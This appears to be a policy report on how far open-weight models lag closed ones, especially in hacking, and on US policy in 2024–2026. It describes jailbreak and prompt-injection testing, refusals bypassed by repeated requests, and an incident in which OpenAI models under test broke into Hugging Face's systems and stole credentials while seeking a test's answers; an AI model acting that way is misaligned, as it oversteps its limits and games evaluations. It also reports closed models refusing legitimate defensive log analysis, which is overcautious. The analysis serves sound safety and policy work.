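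The next table compares these estimates with others that cover only hacking. They come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared models' success at individual hacking tasks and at attacks on simulated networks.

| Estimate by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
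| Epoch AI | The best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap in hacking is closing. UK AISI's newer estimate of the lag is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025, which suggests that open models are catching up faster. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate is at the upper end of UK AISI's newer range, but the two estimates are based on different tests.

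### Why benchmarks can mislead

Public tests tend to understate the gap between open and closed models. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test that asks models to rewrite programs in another language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. PortBench may simply be harder, but *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because developers of open models work harder to improve their scores on public tests.

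Developers can also choose tests that suit their models. The blog Live in the Future calculates that the tests DeepSeek selected implied a lag of only two months for V4 Pro, while CAISI found a lag of eight months using tests it had chosen in advance. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On Epoch AI's index, which combines many hacking tests, GLM-5.3 was more than half a year behind.

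Tests that have become too easy also hide differences between models. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Mythos Preview 99.5%, both so near the maximum that the test could show little difference between them. All these estimates also leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so they understate the gap to the best model that exists.

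Other features of the tests exaggerate the gap. UK AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models, as a determined attacker would. CAISI measured the abilities of American models with safeguards switched off that ordinary customers can't remove. An attacker who has to get past those safeguards may find a slightly weaker open model more useful.

UK AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro, although repetition does not help if the model always gets stuck at the same point.

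In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model lagged by about six months, and by at least four. He thought it did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He also pointed out that a month now contains more progress than it used to. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays constant.

### How long secrecy withholds an ability

If an equally capable open model appears L days after a closed one, a thief who steals the closed model's weights t days after its release is ahead of the public for L − t days. With a lag of 180 days, a theft after 30 days gives the thief a 150-day advantage. A theft that takes 200 days gives no advantage, because by then the thief could have downloaded an equally good model.

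Weights are most valuable to a thief before the model is released. If someone steals them 60 days before release, t is −60 and the advantage grows to 240 days. Developers therefore gain the most from strong security during training and testing, when no customer is using the model.

The lag also limits how much securing model weights can protect everyone else. UK AISI regards it as time for defenders to prepare before the abilities of today's closed models become available without the same safeguards. Kimi K3, whose weights came out 111 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, completed the same simulated attack on a small company network as Mythos. Companies with early access to Mythos had roughly that long to find and fix their security flaws before anyone could privately run a model with some of the same skills.

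K3 had not fully caught up, however. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The average lag can therefore understate the lag in the most dangerous skills. The lag could lengthen if American companies got better at blocking the distillation they accuse Chinese developers of, or if developers removed dangerous skills before publishing their models.

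A single developer can't do much to stop attackers by removing hacking skills from its own model. Moonshot's filtering lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the company's own hacking test to 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so attackers could download a better tool. Even after filtering, K3.1 Pro scored far higher than K3, which had scored 33.3%.

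### Tests of safeguards and dangerous abilities

In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used known tricks to get past its safeguards. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. An attacker who doesn't reveal a malicious purpose would therefore meet little resistance. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, but complied after a few repeated requests.

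In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows how readily the model answers, not how useful its answers would be. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, so such tests measure the least effort that misuse requires.

CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack the model when it worked as an agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks with tools such as email. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in a message or document so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. Resisting these attacks protects the model's honest users, unlike refusals, which protect other people from its users. CAISI tried the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation, and none worked on GLM-5.2. It then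 used software that kept improving its attacks, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the American closed ones.

Tests of dangerous ability gave more reassuring results in mid-2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Both were far behind the best American models, which managed to run any code they chose in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 never did. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

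K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so completing it does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company. These results are already old, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's much higher score on Moonshot's own test suggests that the newest open models are considerably better at hacking than K3, though Moonshot thinks they still trail the best closed ones.

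### Observed misuse and possible harm

There is much less evidence of actual harm than of the ability to cause it. Axios reported in August 2026 that researchers at Dream, a security company, had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. "Open-source" may refer to the software that directs a model, which can also run on closed models, so the report does not establish that the attackers used open weights. Britain's NCSC says that attackers use cheap open models, but it has not said how much damage this has caused.

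The best-known case of misuse involved a closed model, Claude. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* recounts a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in late 2025, in which attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of their work. Anthropic could describe the campaign because it had records of the attackers' requests. Developers have no such records when attackers run open models themselves, so counting known cases would make open models look safer than they are.

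Test results also shouldn't be counted as harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into attacks. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before users receive the update, and those changes reveal which flaw they repair. GLM-5.3 produced working one-click attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The researchers attacked no real users, but the test does show that software makers now have to deliver fixes faster, since attackers with an open model could do the same before users receive the update.

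Chinese open-weight models can already help with serious attacks, and some criminals probably use them, but nobody has shown that publishing the weights increased the total harm. Such an increase would be hard to prove even if it were large.

### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

In July 2026 the benefits of an open model became unusually visible after an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a rigged dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered the public models.

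Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses AI to sort through warnings, detected the intrusion. The security team had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions, and first sent the log to hosted closed models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

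The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines, so the attacker's data and the credentials in the log never left the company. With the model's help, the team reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys within hours. The team estimates that this would usually have taken days.

The attack came from closed models. OpenAI said that several of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had carried it out during testing. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the models were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a hacking test. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, because the models carried it out while they were still under OpenAI's control.

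### What one case can show

The case shows that an open model can help defenders during a real attack, and that safeguards on closed models can hinder legitimate work when it is most urgent. Both arguments for openness had been mostly theoretical. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it described the blocked requests in detail, and the later identification of Anthropic's models fits its account.

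One incident can't show how often this happens, or whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a criminal gang can. Hugging Face also had powerful computers and staff who knew how to run a large model, which most hospitals lack.

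The case is weaker support for publishing ever more capable models, because GLM-5.2 completed the task despite being months behind the best closed models. Reading a log is also a different task from building an attack, so a model without the most dangerous hacking skills might have been good enough. Nobody has reported testing such a model on the same log.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. This argument is persuasive for log analysis, where refusing mostly hurts defenders, but less so for building attacks. The best closed models were much better at building attacks than GLM-5.2, so removing their safeguards would have given attackers abilities that GLM-5.2 did not. Hugging Face itself said that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

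### Whether vetted access would have been enough

A closed developer could have met much of the need by giving approved security teams access to a version with fewer safeguards. This is technically simple, since the American developers had already switched off their services' safeguards for CAISI's tests. If Hugging Face had had such access before the attack, it could probably have analysed the log with a stronger model than GLM-5.2.

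Approval would have had to come before the intrusion, though, because a company that discovers an intruder on a weekend can't wait several days for someone to check its application. The small organisations that most need help are the least likely to have applied in advance. The account would also need protection, because the agent had stolen credentials from Hugging Face's systems and could have used a login for a less restricted model if one had been among them.

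Even with vetted access, Hugging Face would have sent its data to an outside provider, including all the live credentials in the log. A contract can limit what the provider does with such data, but the defender still has to trust the provider. That was awkward in this case because Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it, and if it had asked OpenAI for help, it would have sent the evidence to the company responsible.

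A developer could solve the privacy problem by running its closed model on sealed hardware at the customer's site, but then it would have to protect another copy of its weights. An open model is simpler for an organisation with suitable computers. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test an open model before they need it.

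## United States decisions on closed and open models, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, US policy has repeatedly placed controls on closed models and left open-weight models alone, although published weights are harder to control later. In June 2026, customers of two closed Anthropic models lost access within hours of a letter from the US government. A month later, Hugging Face was running a copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and nobody else could switch it off.

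| Date | Decision | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Advice from a Commerce Department agency | Outside its scope | Monitor, but don't restrict for now |
| January 2025 | Export rule, which the next administration did not enforce | Licence needed to export the weights of the largest | Exempt |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Developer free to choose | Developer free to choose, with government encouragement |
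| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary testing before release | No separate rule |
| June 2026 | Order to Anthropic | Licence needed before foreign nationals could use two models | Unaffected |
| August 2026 | Testing framework | Up to 30 days of government access | Excluded, according to people briefed on it |

### The NTIA report of July 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a public consultation on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and a report on how the government should respond. The term covers large general-purpose models that could also help people cause serious harm, such as by building weapons or breaking into computer systems. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, asked for comments in February 2024 and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models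 with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July.

NTIA used those comments and existing research to weigh benefits such as innovation, transparency and reproducible research against misuse and security threats. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a law firm's summary, the agency applied a marginal risk test, which counts only the risks specific to open weights and leaves out those of AI in general. It found too little evidence to justify restricting the publication of model weights.

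NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence on open-weight models, evaluate it, and then act if necessary, possibly by restricting access to models. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists what evaluation would involve: measuring how long open models take to match closed ones, developing benchmarks that could trigger action, and keeping enough experts in government to interpret the results. NTIA did not conclude that open weights were safe. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its view that even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", and the agency admitted that it offered "relatively little insight" into future models.

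This advice was reasonable in 2024, when the best open models had few dangerous skills. But monitoring works less well for open weights than for most products, because officials who discover that a published model is dangerous can restrict only later models. The plan therefore depends on someone deciding in advance which test result, or how short a lag, would justify acting. CAISI now measures the lag, as NTIA wanted, but the government has not published a threshold for acting.

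### The export rule of January 2025 and its repeal

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which covered exports of advanced chips and AI models. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted published weights, and also closed models less powerful than the best open one.

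Both exemptions follow from the idea of marginal risk, and they meant that the boundary of the rule would move as open models improved. Critics thought it contradictory that a Chinese company could not have bought an American developer's closed weights without a licence, but could have downloaded the same weights for free if the developer had published them. The contradiction was mostly theoretical, because the companies with the most capable closed models had strong commercial reasons not to publish their weights.

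In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, calling it burdensome and harmful to American innovation. It chose not to enforce the rule in the meantime. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration left the choice between open and closed release to developers but promised a supportive environment for open models, partly because they could become global standards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, note that Washington sees geostrategic value in such models, and argue that governments promoting them have mostly neglected the risks.

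### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to block most hacking and some other dangerous uses, on 9 June 2026. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement took effect immediately. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

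Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Over the weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff began meeting officials almost daily.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter granting this permission left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and let Lutnick change the list at any time. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a small group of partners, as the government had requested. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that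 this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

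### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The government gave two connected reasons. Officials believed that someone had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and they feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a copy of the letter for the second reason. Axios adds that Amazon had raised the concern about the safeguards and that the administration thought Anthropic had not taken it seriously.

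Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It still supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided the law set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

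Outsiders can't settle this dispute because neither side has published the demonstration. The government later lifted the controls, but that could be because Anthropic fixed a real problem or because the problem was small. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already poor before the letter. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist earlier in the year. Some observers therefore suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out.

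Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies a disagreement about principle underlying the one about facts. A government could restrict only models that give an adversary something new, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if that ability is already common. Anthropic relied on the first principle when it pointed to its competitors' models. Hoefer thinks the second is stronger than critics admit, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. The second is also easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do.

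The order named only two models, so it also did not cover a more capable successor that only Anthropic's staff could use. Some reports suggested that such a model finished training that same month. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026), which supports the administration's actions, estimates that in early 2026 companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones. A spy who stole an undisclosed model would get abilities that the US government might not yet have or know about. The institute wants companies to disclose their strongest models to the government even if they don't plan to release them.

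### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department regularly sends such letters to chip makers about specific Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), this letter was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national.

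The hardest legal question is whether Anthropic exported anything. A user in Canada who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the weights stay in the data centre. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department said that remote use of software was not an export if the customer received no code or technology. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

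The two laws cited in the letter raise further problems. One lets the department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, a power that an expert told Reuters the department had never used before. The other concerns military intelligence in specific countries such as China and Russia, so it is a questionable basis for barring a Canadian office worker. Mayer Brown nevertheless thinks the models' known hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

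Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law on emerging technologies requires. They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested all of them by the same standard.

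An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The withdrawal on 30 June then removed the restriction the customer was challenging. This benefits the government, which can use the same letter again without a court having confirmed that it is lawful. As a clearer approach, Mayer Brown suggests that the department publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer.

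### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an order that relied on cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, directs agencies to create a secret set of tests for hacking ability. The NSA director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

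Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. They can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. They can also choose those partners together with the government, so that operators of power grids or hospitals, for example, can fix their systems early. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of government access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

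The official text does not mention open weights. It also states that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licences for developing, publishing or releasing models. The letter of 12 June did not formally contradict this, because Lutnick relied on a separate law. But a company reading both documents that month would have struggled to tell whether it needed government permission.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme fails if important developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the dangers. It adds that federal systems holding details of many companies' models could attract attackers. The order requires safeguards against hackers and insiders while the government has access, but unlike the EU and Californian laws, it does not require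 developers to secure their weights.

A related presidential memorandum of 5 June deals with theft more directly. It tells defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI. This help could include joint testing and technical support, which are part of what Nevo considers necessary for SL5.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The White House briefed selected companies on the finished framework on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing several people briefed on the meetings, that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. It excludes open models and specifies that nothing in it should restrict them once they are released. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon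 and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption, and Fortune (2026) writes that open-weight models appear to have been left out.

The exclusion is therefore well reported, but no official text confirms it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). No later change to the exclusion seems to have become public by early December, though a change to an unpublished document could easily go unnoticed.

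During the 30 days, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who uses it, which would also make theft harder. The people briefed said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and that various officials, rather than a single agency, will run the reviews. It was also unclear whether allied governments could be trusted partners.

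Smaller companies objected to the secrecy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Some fear that an official review will make closed models look safer to customers, who may avoid open models whose developers had no chance to take part.

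The exclusion spares open developers a delay, but it leaves out the models for which testing before release matters most, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released. Supporters can fairly answer that open models lag behind closed ones, so the government will usually have tested similar abilities already, but those tests don't measure how easily users can remove a particular open model's safeguards. An August article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

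### Stopping a service and recalling a file

Lutnick's letter worked because every request to Fable 5 went through computers that Anthropic controlled. Khawam (2026) contrasts this with published weights, which the developer can no longer control, and argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. US export rules also generally exclude software that anyone can obtain freely.

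An ordinary trade restriction has little effect in the case of Z.ai. The company is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what Americans may export to it, but Americans can still download its models.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on Chinese models in November. The committees compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. Removing the equipment was slow and expensive, but inspectors could find it, whereas companies can adapt an open model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

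A government can still restrict the chips and cloud services that large models need, or stop its own agencies from using certain models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the United States was relying on procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors, and had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models.

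### The case for restricting release

Some people conclude from this asymmetry that governments should act before publication, because publication can't be reversed. On this view, a government with a given tolerance for risk should demand stronger evidence of safety before open release than before closed release.

There is also more evidence now than when NTIA wrote its report. The House committees say that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This is one of the clearest reported cases of harm involving an open-weight developer's model, but DeepSeek also sells hosted access, so the attacker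 may not have run downloaded weights.

The main objection to restricting open models is that American law can't stop Chinese companies from publishing theirs. If the United States restricted only its own developers, attackers and everyone else would download Chinese models such as Kimi or GLM instead. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models whatever Washington does, so shutting down American ones would push them towards Chinese models. This argument against a ban is strong for models no better than those already available, but much weaker for an American model well ahead of every open rival.

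### The case against depending on closed suppliers

Others see the events of June 2026 as an argument for open weights. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 lost access to the model on a Friday evening for almost three weeks, though they had done nothing wrong. An organisation with downloaded weights and suitable computers would have kept working. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the EU to develop its own AI.

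How much this matters depends on how easily a customer can switch. Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors remained available, so many customers only had to use a weaker model for a while. Defenders who relied on Mythos 5 for its unusual hacking skill had no equal substitute, even among open models. Downloaded weights would still have given them a weaker model to use if they had lost access to all the others.

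Open weights give an organisation less independence than they seem to. The largest models run on expensive, mostly American chips, and the US government can restrict access to them. A company that rents servers can lose access to them even if it keeps the weights. A developer that publishes one model also need not publish the next. The House committees note that the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If it did, foreign customers could keep the copies they had, but those copies would fall further behind with each new release.

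Even people who worry about open weights often want more American open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States will leave the field to China unless it makes safer open-weight models a national priority. The House committees also recommend building an American alternative to Chinese models. That would reduce dependence on Chinese developers, but the government would still have to decide which American models are too dangerous to publish. Its August framework reportedly leaves that decision to the models' developers.
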